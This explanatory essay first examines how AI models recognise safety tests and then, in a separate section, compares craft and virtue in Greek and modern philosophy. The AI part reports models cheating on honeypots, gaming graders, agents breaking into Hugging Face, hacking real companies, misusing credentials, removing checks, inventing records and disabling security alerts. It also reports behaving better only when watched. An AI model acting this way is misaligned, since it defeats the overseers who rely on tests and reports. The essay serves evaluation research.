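*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes the capability to recognise a test from the propensity to act differently as a result. It cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings.

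To test whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, a researcher can run an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only what the model believes about it. This gives better evidence than comparing runs in which the model noticed the test with runs in which it didn't, because the test may be most obvious in the most extreme scenarios, where the model might behave differently anyway.

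*WARP* tested web-browsing agents on pages containing hidden instructions from an attacker. On one benchmark, adding an explicit sign that the agent was being tested lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. A note of the same length that did not mention a test had no such effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured whether models' own values biased their answers. The bias fell sharply for almost all models when they were told that the prompt was designed to test their behaviour. Hobbhahn describes a related experiment in which removing thoughts about being tested from models' written reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting such thoughts made it less common.

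A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, shows how much telling a model about a test could change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

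Across a set of such honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws, it cheated, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. Its lower cheating rate on the honeypots may therefore be largely due to its being better at recognising them. As peralice says, this is very tentative, because the work took only a couple of days and the one-line comparison covered a single honeypot.

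OpenAI found that six models all behaved less safely in a safety test than in similar moments of real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). One would expect the opposite from a model that recognises tests. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings that it comes across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae gives the gaps between test and real use as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

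The models' written reasoning suggests why. It mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, but it often misidentified the test's purpose. Some models took it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their materials. On that reading, a warning in the middle of a task looks like a trick they should ignore. Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they identified the true purpose, and 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

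Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose shifted their scores substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The study's real and test cases match only approximately, and its sample was small, with six models from one company.

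These results are more consistent than they first appear. The notes in *Value Leakage* and in peralice's experiment announced a test and also said that it concerned behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the apparent purpose of a test also mattered for Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 models, concludes that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

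Capability tests can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure information on the web but instead worked out which benchmark it was in and decrypted the answers. A score that includes such runs overstates how well the model searches.

### Why better recognition makes a clean record weaker evidence

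A short calculation shows what happens to the evidence if a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it breaks a rule in a share m of the runs where it notices nothing, and it recognises a share r of its test runs, then the violation rate in testing is

(1 − r) × m.

In use, there is no test for the system to recognise, so the rate is m. Suppose a system has an m of 5% and is given 100 test runs.

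| Share of test runs recognised | Violation rate in testing | Chance of a clean record in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 95% |

The safe system never breaks the rule, so its record is always clean. If the unsafe system recognises no tests, a clean record is about 170 times as likely to come from the safe system as from the unsafe one. If the unsafe system recognises 90% of tests, a clean record is less than twice as likely to come from the safe one, so it hardly helps the evaluator choose between them. The unsafe system's tendency to break the rule is the same in every row, and only its capability to recognise tests changes.

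The upper limit on m from a record without failures weakens in the same way, because only the runs that the system doesn't recognise as tests count towards it. If the system completes 1,000 runs without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests, the limit is about 3% rather than 0.3%.

By this reckoning, moderate recognition weakens the evidence only to a limited extent. If a system recognised 43% of its tests, 1,000 clean runs would still be worth 570. But the unrecognised runs are unlikely to be a random sample. The tests that evaluators care about most, with high stakes and a clear opportunity to do harm, may be the easiest to recognise, and the unrecognised ones may be mostly routine.

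The calculation assumes perfect behaviour in every recognised test, which is the worst case for the evaluator. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7% of runs when told about the benchmark. At the other extreme, a system that behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test could recognise every test without weakening the evidence. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be consistent in this way and may mention its suspicion. To confirm this consistency, however, an evaluator has to know how the system behaves when it suspects nothing, and that is harder to find out as the system gets better at recognising tests.

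### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right, without having it act. In one example, the model is a babysitter and must choose between exposing a child to something lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that answers to such questions are weak evidence of what an agent built on the same model would do.

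They identify two assumptions behind these questionnaires. The first, which most benchmarks also have to make, is that behaviour generalises from the situations in the test to other real situations. The second, which they think researchers have neglected, is that a language model's answers generalise to its behaviour when a scaffold connects it to tools and memory.

An agent's situation differs from that of a model answering a questionnaire. The model answering a questionnaire might be told in a few sentences that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email about a new version, and would have to work out that any of it mattered. The questionnaire offers two answers, while the agent can combine many small steps that may each look harmless. The agent can also react to the results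 of each step, and its scaffold may prompt it to plan and keep notes.

A questionnaire that measures one of a model's propensities also assumes that the model can predict its own behaviour, which is a capability, and that it tends to report its predictions truthfully, which is a second propensity. Models often give different answers when an evaluator rewords a question without changing its meaning. If those answers are predictions about the same situation, some of them must be false.

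Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite supports their conclusion better than the rest. They mention a scaffold that raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that scaffolds change what a model can do but is weak evidence that they change what it tends to do. Studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out the same requests as agents are much more relevant. So is an experiment in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. PropensityBench also supports their conclusion, since its models could nearly always identify the harmful tools as forbidden but still used them under pressure.

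A defender of questionnaires could reply that a test need not resemble what it predicts. Psychologists can learn who is outgoing by asking questions about parties, without observing anyone at one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires could in principle predict the behaviour of AI agents too, but they call this an open empirical question. They argue that AI researchers who draw conclusions about agents from questionnaires should show that the answers correlate with behaviour, as psychologists have to. They also allow that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks when the product is a chatbot, because answering questions is then what the system does in use.

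The argument against relying on answers alone is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that watching an agent act is enough. Hsu and Arnesen found gaps of up to 37 points in tests that did observe agents acting. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a related concern from Anthropic, which argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

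Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking a safety test on systems whose behaviour is already known, including some that researchers have trained to misbehave. If the test doesn't detect those, it isn't measuring the tendency to misbehave. They acknowledge that a test could pass this check and still miss a system that recognises it is being tested and hides its behaviour.

### What the Hugging Face investigation could establish

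OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers, which had been the first explanation.

Investigators could establish with some confidence what the agents did, but why they did it is less certain. The break-in fits either explanation, so choosing between them depends on what the agents wrote to each other and in their reasoning, which may be incomplete. Both explanations also involve a test score, so neither shows what the same agents would have done in a job that had no score to pursue.

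An experiment at Anthropic suggests that this difference can be large. Qi and colleagues (August 2026) deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed and unsolvable training tasks they could find, as *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes. In a simulation of the conditions before the Hugging Face attack, it chose to hack. Yet it behaved no worse than the ordinary model in tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

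A developer who saw only the ordinary safety tests would have thought this model safe, while the hacking tests alone would have led them to expect misbehaviour everywhere. The model might also be unsafe in use, because a programmer's automatic checks could closely resemble a grader.

A system can also mistake real use for a test. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a commentary from August 2026, describes how a misunderstanding left Anthropic's hacking tests connected to the internet in 141,006 runs. In three of them, models hacked real companies that they at first thought were part of the exercise. One model stopped when it realised the target was real, and the other two carried on. If a system behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, an evaluator needs to know how often it will make that mistake in use.

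### Making tests more like use

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists the main remedies. Evaluators can make tests more like real use, developers can keep information about tests out of the training material, and researchers can alter a model's internal activations to suppress its awareness of being tested. Suppression can expose behaviour that a model would otherwise hide, but *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* warns against treating awareness as a single quantity. The results could shift in different directions depending on whether researchers suppress a model's suspicion that its safety is being tested or its suspicion that its ability is being tested.

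The most thoroughly tested way to make tests realistic is to use real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the older model's final reply and having the new model write its own. Evaluators count the undesirable replies to predict how common they will be after release. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions for 20 types of bad behaviour so that it could check them later.

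Across several releases, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. The predictions were better than the company's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, at predicting the behaviours that changed most. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big, so a single worrying prediction could still be a false alarm.

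Replayed conversations also seem hard for models to distinguish from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the examples from some traditional benchmarks. But this evidence relies on what a model reports and writes, so it could miss cases where the model recognises a test without saying so.

The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Past conversations may also poorly predict what people will ask of a more capable model. And because the method mostly examines one reply at a time, it might miss a plan carried out over many steps.

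Agents are harder to replay, because repeating their actions on live systems could do damage. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools instead. When the imitating model had access to the original code and to records of earlier tool responses, a classifier could tell simulated runs from real ones little better than chance. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a run is a test, even when the conversation is real.

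Outside evaluators rarely have private conversations to replay. When OpenAI replayed chats from WildChat, a public collection, instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI reports that the public data worked least well for technical tasks and agents, the area where the Hugging Face attack occurred.

Tests based on real incidents can cover rarer and more serious failures. After incidents with a new model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. Safety tests need this link between results and use, but the finding is the developer's own, and such tests start from failures that have already happened.

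OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits. The audits use AI agents with a large computing budget to search for failures. Infobae reports that the audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. Like red-teaming, these audits can show that a failure is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

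Monitoring a system in use avoids the need to infer its behaviour from tests. One of OpenAI's internal agents switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and it thought the instruction covered the alerts. A test designer might never have thought to check for this. But monitoring catches a failure only once it has begun, which is too late if the harm is severe and quick. Some kinds of monitoring also depend on reasoning that people can read, and OpenAI cautions that future models may reason less legibly or conceal their intentions.

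### How release decisions use the evidence

Developers often report ability and conduct separately when they release a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 report, describes both kinds of finding. On ability, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 in exercises related to biological threats, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had still not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. On conduct, Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be low.

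The two findings for a model like Opus 5.5 need different checks. The 8.4 days are an estimate of how much the model helps people who want its help, not of what it would do unprompted. In 36% of transcripts, the model's recognition that it was being tested affected a choice. This mainly affects the finding about conduct. It makes a low estimate of misalignment less certain but doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

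Unsafe behaviour in tests can be enough to stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer can decide that a release is too risky without knowing how often a failure would occur in use. Hsu and Arnesen's findings mean that such a test may make a model look worse than it is, but delaying a safe model is usually a less serious mistake than releasing a dangerous one.

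The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists a model's propensities, as well as its capabilities, as sources of systemic risk. A company that follows the code therefore cannot assess a model by its capabilities alone. But propensities are still hard to infer from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

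These claims support one another in a way that more tests of the same kind would not. A clean record in testing is more convincing if nothing in training encouraged the model to fake good behaviour, and a clean record in internal use is more convincing if monitors would have noticed an attempt to misbehave. Apollo's team of six has four months for the work and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

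## How does skill in a craft differ from excellence of character?

Ancient Greek philosophers asked whether being a good person is a kind of skill. Their word techne, usually translated as "craft", meant reasoned skill in making something or bringing it about. The Greeks applied it to carpentry, medicine, generalship and flute-playing. Arete, or excellence, is the quality that makes a thing or person good. A sharp knife has arete, but philosophers mostly discussed excellence of character, usually called virtue in English.

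People acquire both craft and virtue by practice, and both take judgement as well as rules. But if justice were simply a craft, someone who did wrong on purpose would be better than someone who did it by mistake. Plato set out this puzzle in one of his shorter dialogues.

### Plato's puzzle

In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who claims he has never met anyone better than himself at anything. Hippias once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made, from his ring to his sandals. He has just lectured on Homer, and he says that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that truthful men and liars are opposites.

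Socrates argues that the person best able to lie about arithmetic is also the person best able to tell the truth about it. If someone asked Hippias for three times 700, he could give a wrong answer every time, because he knows the right one. A man who couldn't do sums might try to lie and accidentally say 2,100. Socrates says the same of geometry and astronomy, and concludes that the truthful man and the liar are not opposites.

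Hippias protests that Achilles says false things without meaning to, but Odysseus does so deliberately, and that the law is much harder on deliberate wrongdoers. Socrates answers that deliberate wrongdoers seem to him the better people, though he admits that he keeps changing his mind. He argues that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't go any faster, and that anyone would rather have feet that limp on purpose than feet that can't help limping. Similarly, a doctor who harms patients deliberately knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake. Hippias accepts these examples, but he refuses to agree that a person's mind as a whole is better if it does wrong deliberately than if it does so unintentionally.

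Socrates then argues for it in steps:

1. Justice is a power of the soul, a kind of knowledge, or both.
2. So the more powerful and knowledgeable soul is the more just one, and it is also the better soul.
3. The better soul has more power to do both fine and shameful things. When it does something shameful, it does so on purpose, whereas a worse soul does so by mistake.
4. A good man is a man with a good soul.
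5. So the man who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

Hippias says that he cannot agree. Socrates says that he can't agree with himself either, and the dialogue ends a few lines later.

By this reasoning, an accountant who embezzles money is a better person than one who loses the same amount through incompetence. Most people would say that the embezzler is the better accountant but the worse person, but they would then have to explain which step in the reasoning is wrong.

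One reply to this argument relies on the words "if there be such a man". In other dialogues, Socrates holds that nobody does wrong willingly, because everyone wants what is good and wrongdoers are mistaken about what that is. If he is right, the conclusion is harmless because nobody fits the description in the last step.

The examples are also weaker than they look, because slow runners can run slowly on purpose too. A man whose best time for a mile is ten minutes can choose to take twenty. A deliberate failure therefore proves neither skill nor a lack of it. The examples are convincing because we imagine that the person who fails on purpose could have succeeded.

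Aristotle, Plato's pupil, criticised the dialogue in his *Metaphysics*. He objected that a liar is someone who prefers to deceive, not just anyone who can. He added that a man who "limps on purpose" is only imitating a limp. A man who made himself lame on purpose would presumably be worse than one who was lame by accident, and Aristotle thought the same was true of character.

### The guardian who could steal

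Plato has Socrates use a similar argument in the first book of the *Republic*, against Polemarchus's suggestion that a just man is useful for keeping other people's money safe. Socrates replies that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and that whoever is best at protecting people from a disease is also best at giving it to them unnoticed. A general who guards his own camp well is good at stealing the enemy's plans. Socrates concludes that if the just man is good at guarding money, he must also be good at stealing it, which makes him a kind of thief, and Polemarchus says he no longer knows what he meant.

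A bank that hires a locksmith to look after its safe needs someone who knows how safes open, but a burglar needs the same knowledge. The bank can't tell from the locksmith's skill whether he will come back at night to rob it.

Elsewhere, Plato gives craft a good aim of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, Socrates says in the *Gorgias* that someone with a craft, unlike someone with a mere knack, can explain what he does and seeks the welfare of whatever he looks after, as a doctor seeks the welfare of the body. On this view, a poisoner who uses medical knowledge isn't practising medicine, and a thief isn't practising the craft of guarding.

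That would avoid the conclusion that the just man is a thief. But a poisoner may know as much about the body as a doctor does, so something besides knowledge must distinguish them. Philosophers still disagree about whether this other element can be part of a skill.

### What a good product proves

In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares virtue with craft. He writes that people become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and that they become just by doing just acts. He adds that people who keep building badly become bad builders.

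Aristotle points out that even in grammar, people can produce correct work without having the skill. He is answering the objection that people must already be just to do just acts, as they must already know grammar to write grammatical sentences. A man may produce a correct sentence by chance or because somebody prompts him, and he is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge. A tourist, for example, can read a perfect Portuguese sentence out of a phrase book without knowing any Portuguese.

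Even in a craft, a good product doesn't prove that its maker is skilled. But we can still judge the product itself. A pot either holds water or leaks, no matter who made it or why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Aristotle, the value of what a craftsman makes lies in the thing made, whereas the value of a virtuous action depends on the person who does it. That person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm state of character. Of these, a craft requires only the knowledge. For virtue, Aristotle thinks knowledge matters little and the other two conditions count for everything.

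Suppose a cashier gives each of four customers £20 too much, and all four hand it back. The first does so by accident, when he returns an unwanted receipt with the extra note folded inside. The second returns it because the manager is watching. The third has just won at the races and feels generous, but on any other day she would have kept the money. The fourth returns it because it isn't hers, as she would on any day. The till balances in all four cases, but only the fourth customer meets all of Aristotle's conditions.

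Aristotle can still call the others' actions just, in the sense that a just person would do the same, but he denies that they acted in the way a just person does. The cashier may not care about the difference, since she only needs her till to balance, but an employer thinking of hiring one of the four would care a great deal.

The condition that an act be chosen "for its own sake" makes better sense if it excludes only ulterior reasons, such as a reward or a watching manager, than if it also excludes any thought of the cashier. The fourth customer can return the money so that the cashier won't have to make up the loss and still meet the condition, because that is choosing the act for what makes it just.

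Aristotle treats pleasure and pain as a test of character. Someone who gladly gives up bodily pleasures is temperate, while someone who resents giving them up is not. Skill in a craft has no such test, because a plumber who hates the job can still be an excellent plumber.

This can seem harsh on people who struggle to be honest and manage it anyway. They may deserve more credit than someone who has never felt tempted. But deserving credit for effort is different from having an honest character, and someone who has to fight the temptation every time is more likely to give in eventually.

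### Mistakes on purpose

Aristotle directly answers Plato's puzzle in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that in a craft, someone who makes mistakes willingly is preferable to someone who makes them unwillingly, but that the reverse is true in the virtues and in practical wisdom. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to live, as opposed to how to bring about a particular result such as health.

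Everyday excuses support his view. If a pianist plays wrong notes at a children's party and explains that she did it on purpose, nobody thinks less of her playing. Saying that she forgot the right notes would be a poorer excuse. But if a man ignores his friend's birthday, saying that he did it on purpose makes things worse, and he would do better to say that he forgot.

Aristotle connects the difference between skill and character to a difference between making and acting. A builder works for the sake of the house, whereas good action is its own end. A skilled builder may therefore have a reason from outside the craft to build badly. For example, a film director might want a wall that falls down during a scene, and a builder who provides one has not shown poor workmanship.

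An error in a craft departs from one limited standard, which a person can have good reason to set aside. Practical wisdom concerns the good life in general, so it is hard to see what reason outside it could justify an error in how to live. Suppose a woman lies to a violent man about where his wife is hiding. If lying was the right thing to do, all things considered, it wasn't a mistake in practical wisdom. If she instead lies to cheat the wife out of her savings, and knows that it is wrong, she can't appeal to some further standard by which she was living well.

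This also deals with an apparent exception to Aristotle's rule. A kind father may deliberately shout harshly at a child who is about to run into the road. His harshness isn't an error, because kindness requires him to shout at that moment.

Aristotle also notes that a person can be bad at a craft, but nobody can have practical wisdom and be bad at it, because it is already a form of excellence. He also thinks that people can forget a craft but not practical wisdom. A violinist who hasn't played for twenty years may have lost her technique, but forgetting doesn't explain why a man who used to be fair now takes bribes.

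Aristotle thought that pleasure and pain can ruin a man's judgement about what to do, though they don't affect his belief about the angles of a triangle. For example, an engineer who has accepted a large bribe from a contractor can still calculate the load on a beam, but he may find it harder to see why the contract should go to somebody else.

Good planning is not enough for practical wisdom. Aristotle says that a clever bad man may calculate correctly and get what he set out to get, but that what he gets is a great evil. A gang that plans a perfect robbery, for example, has reasoned well about the means to a bad end.

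### Capacities for opposites

The claim about willing error describes how people judge one another, but it doesn't explain why craft and virtue differ in this way. Aristotle's account of capacities partly explains the difference.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle separates capacities that involve reasoning from those that don't. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease, because anyone who understands what makes a body healthy also understands what would make it ill. Similarly, a mechanic who knows how brakes work also knows how to make them fail. Aristotle adds that the two uses are not quite equal, since medical knowledge is about health in its own right and about disease only as the lack of health.

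Something hot automatically warms anything it touches that can be warmed. Medicine can make a patient well or ill, so if it also worked automatically, Aristotle argues, a doctor who met a patient would have to do both at the same time, which is impossible. Something else must therefore determine which she does, and he says it is desire or choice. Once the doctor decisively wants one of them, and the circumstances are right, she does it.

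Aristotle calls a virtue a hexis, a settled state that, unlike a skill, inclines its possessor one way. At the start of Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that everyone uses "justice" to mean a state that disposes people to do what is just and to wish for it. He compares such states to health, which makes people walk in a healthy way and never makes them limp.

| | What it can lead to | What settles the matter |
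|---|---|---|
| Heat | Heating only | Contact with something that it can heat |
| Medicine | Health or disease | The doctor's desire or choice |
| Justice | Just acts | The just person's own wish for what is just, which is part of the state |

If this is right, Plato's argument fails at its first step. Justice can't be only a power or a kind of knowledge, because someone could use either to do wrong. Justice determines how a person uses her powers and knowledge. The embezzling accountant is more skilled than his muddled colleague but less just, which isn't odd if skill and justice are separate qualities.

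A just person is still able to do wrong. A fair and experienced judge, for example, knows better than most people how to rig a trial. She is therefore unlike a hot stone, which can only heat what it touches. Aristotle defines virtue as a state concerned with choice, so the judge's fairness consists partly in how she chooses.

A person whose character inclines her only one way is still choosing. A woman who would never consider poisoning her aunt for the inheritance, for example, could buy the poison tomorrow, and nothing prevents her except that she doesn't want to.

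Aristotle's terms are less neatly separated than the table suggests. In Book VI, he calls craft a state too, "a state of capacity to make" that involves true reasoning. That seems fair, since a good carpenter's skill may be as firm as anyone's honesty, so firmness alone doesn't distinguish virtue from craft. The difference is that the carpenter could use her skill to make a sound chair or one that collapses, while the just person's state includes a wish to act justly and not unjustly.

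### When good practice fails

Aristotle's claim that a craft product has its merit in itself suits carpentry better than medicine, because a patient may die despite excellent treatment or recover despite careless treatment. Aristotle quotes the line "art loves chance and chance loves art" from the playwright Agathon.

Many of the causes that doctors rely on work only most of the time. Aristotle describes a doctor who reasons backwards from health. To be healthy, the patient needs a certain evenness in the body, and to have that he needs warmth, which the doctor can supply. Warmth usually works, but now and then something unusual interferes, and the doctor cannot predict when.

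Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, called crafts like medicine stochastic, from a Greek word for aiming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he contrasted them with carpentry. If a carpenter has the right tools and materials but doesn't end up with a house, the carpenter has made a mistake. A doctor can do everything correctly and still fail by chance, as can a ship's pilot who meets a freak storm.

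Alexander therefore distinguished a doctor's task from her goal. The goal is the patient's health, but the task is to try everything possible to achieve it. A doctor who has done that has completed her task even if the patient dies.

His distinction makes doctors harder to judge. If eight patients in ten recover with a treatment and five in ten recover without it, recovery is only 1.6 times as likely with the treatment, so a patient's family learns very little about the doctor from one recovery. To judge her practice directly, they would have to know some medicine.

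The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, regarded virtue as the craft of living and placed its whole value in the practice. In *On Ends*, a set of dialogues that Cicero wrote in the first century BC, the Stoic speaker Cato describes a marksman whose purpose is to do everything he can to aim straight. A wise person aims at things like health in the same way. He prefers to get them, but the good lies in how he pursues them. Cato therefore compares wisdom to acting or dancing, where the end is the performance itself, rather than to medicine or navigation. He calls even dancing an imperfect comparison, because a virtuous action involves all the virtues, while no single dance movement includes every step.

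Plutarch, a later critic of the Stoics, thought this made the archer absurd, because he would be doing everything in his power to hit the target only for the sake of doing everything in his power. The Stoics can reasonably reply that something similar is true of games. A woman who plays chess purely for pleasure still has to try to win, or she isn't really playing, and she can want to win while believing that the value lies in playing.

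The comparison is harder to accept when somebody else's life depends on the result. Patients don't want a doctor who sees their recovery merely as a chance to practise medicine well. The Stoics could answer that concern for other people is part of acting well, so a wise doctor would sincerely try to save her patient. But they would still have to say that nothing truly good was lost if the patient died, because they held that virtue is the only good.

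The performing arts blur Aristotle's line between making and acting, because dancing leaves no separate product in which its merit could lie. His other contrasts still hold. A dancer who stumbles on purpose in a comic scene is no worse a dancer for it, and she is equally skilled whether she dances for love or to pay the rent. Likewise, a doctor who tries everything possible for a patient because she wants the fee has completed the task of medicine as Alexander defines it, but she has not met Aristotle's conditions for virtue.

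In their own answer to Plato's puzzle, the Stoics accepted that virtue is a craft but denied that an expert in it would ever do wrong on purpose. They could say this because they did not divide the soul into reason and desires that might oppose it. On their view, a person who hesitates is switching between two judgements. Someone who securely knew what was good would act on that knowledge, because nothing in him would oppose it.

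Their answer depends on whether people can knowingly act against their better judgement. A man who opens a second bottle of wine, saying that he will regret it, appears to do so. The Stoics would say that he has changed his mind at that moment. Aristotle, and Plato in works such as the *Republic*, thought that desire could overcome reason. If they were right, knowing how to live well is not enough to make someone do it, and an expert could still do wrong on purpose.

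### Is virtue a skill after all?

In her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978), Philippa Foot used the contrast between willing and unwilling error to argue that virtue, unlike a skill, is not a mere capacity, because it has to engage a person's will.

In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), Linda Zagzebski distinguished virtues from the skills that go with them. Compassion is a virtue that involves wanting to relieve suffering. Knowing what to say to someone in mourning is a skill that helps a compassionate person do that. But a person can have the skill without the virtue. A funeral salesman may know exactly what to say to a widow and care only about selling her the expensive coffin.

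Gary Watson argued that when a strong tennis player loses because she made only a half-hearted effort, the result doesn't count against her skill, whereas a half-hearted effort to pull a man out of a river does count against someone's character. Much earlier, Xenophon wrote a dialogue in which Socrates says that some landowners have the knowledge and means to improve their estates but are unwilling to do so. They lack diligence, which he thinks a person needs in addition to knowledge.

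Fairness does not seem to be a skill. Somebody who stops caring about fairness thereby becomes less fair, whereas somebody who stops caring about tennis remains just as skilled at it, at least for a while.

Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares virtue with demanding skills such as playing the piano, and contrasts both with routines such as driving the same way to work every day. A piano pupil begins by copying her teacher, but she also has to learn why he plays as he does and want to improve. Virtue develops similarly. A child at first shares her sweets because her mother tells her to. Years later, she can work out for herself when a gift would help a friend and when it would only embarrass him.

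Plato thought that anyone with a craft must have a similar understanding. In the *Laws*, he contrasts a doctor who works only from experience with one who understands his treatments and explains the reasons to his patients. Comparing virtue with skill therefore helps explain how virtue can come from practice without being a mindless habit.

It doesn't answer the argument about caring, however. A confidence trickster may also begin by copying a master, come to understand why each trick works and want to improve. If he can have everything Annas finds in a demanding skill, virtue needs something more. Annas agrees that it does, since she holds that a virtuous person is committed to what is good.

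### Can commitment belong to a skill?

Matt Stichter goes further than Annas, arguing in *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018) that virtues are skills. He draws on psychological research into how people set goals, monitor their progress and correct their mistakes. Becoming an expert takes years of practice, and few people practise that long without being committed to what they are doing. Commitment would then be a normal part of skill, and would not distinguish virtue from other skills.

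That is good evidence that people need commitment to acquire a skill, but weaker evidence that commitment is part of the skill once they have it. A concert pianist who wakes up with no interest in music can still play a concert that evening, though her technique will fade over months if she stops practising. By contrast, a man who loses all interest in honesty has already lost the virtue, even if he has not yet told a lie.

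Virtue also depends on a person's motives in a way that skill does not. A pianist might have practised for twenty years out of love of music, fear of her father or a wish to be famous, and her playing could be equally good in each case. But Aristotle requires a just person to choose just acts for their own sake.

A better argument for including commitment comes from professions. When people call someone a good doctor, they usually mean that she knows medicine and can be expected to use it for her patients. If she started to poison them, few people would still call her a good doctor. Plato's claim in the *Gorgias* fits this usage, because it makes the patient's welfare part of what medicine is.

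But "a good doctor" can mean someone who is good at medicine or someone whom patients can trust, and the argument works only for the second meaning. A medical board can strike off a doctor for poisoning someone without finding that he lacks knowledge of drugs. His careful choice of doses may even be part of the case against him. The profession requires both skill and commitment to patients because neither guarantees the other.

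Defenders of virtue as a skill could reply that this notion of skill is too narrow. They could define a skill as an ability together with a commitment to its proper end. Virtue might then be a skill, distinguished from other skills by its end. Losing interest is an acceptable reason to give up chess but not honesty.

Little of the original disagreement remains, because Foot and Watson could accept that a virtuous person has abilities and a commitment to using them well, and object only to calling the combination a skill. The combination also doesn't change Aristotle's answer to Plato's puzzle, since the abilities can still serve opposite ends and only the commitment rules out one of them.

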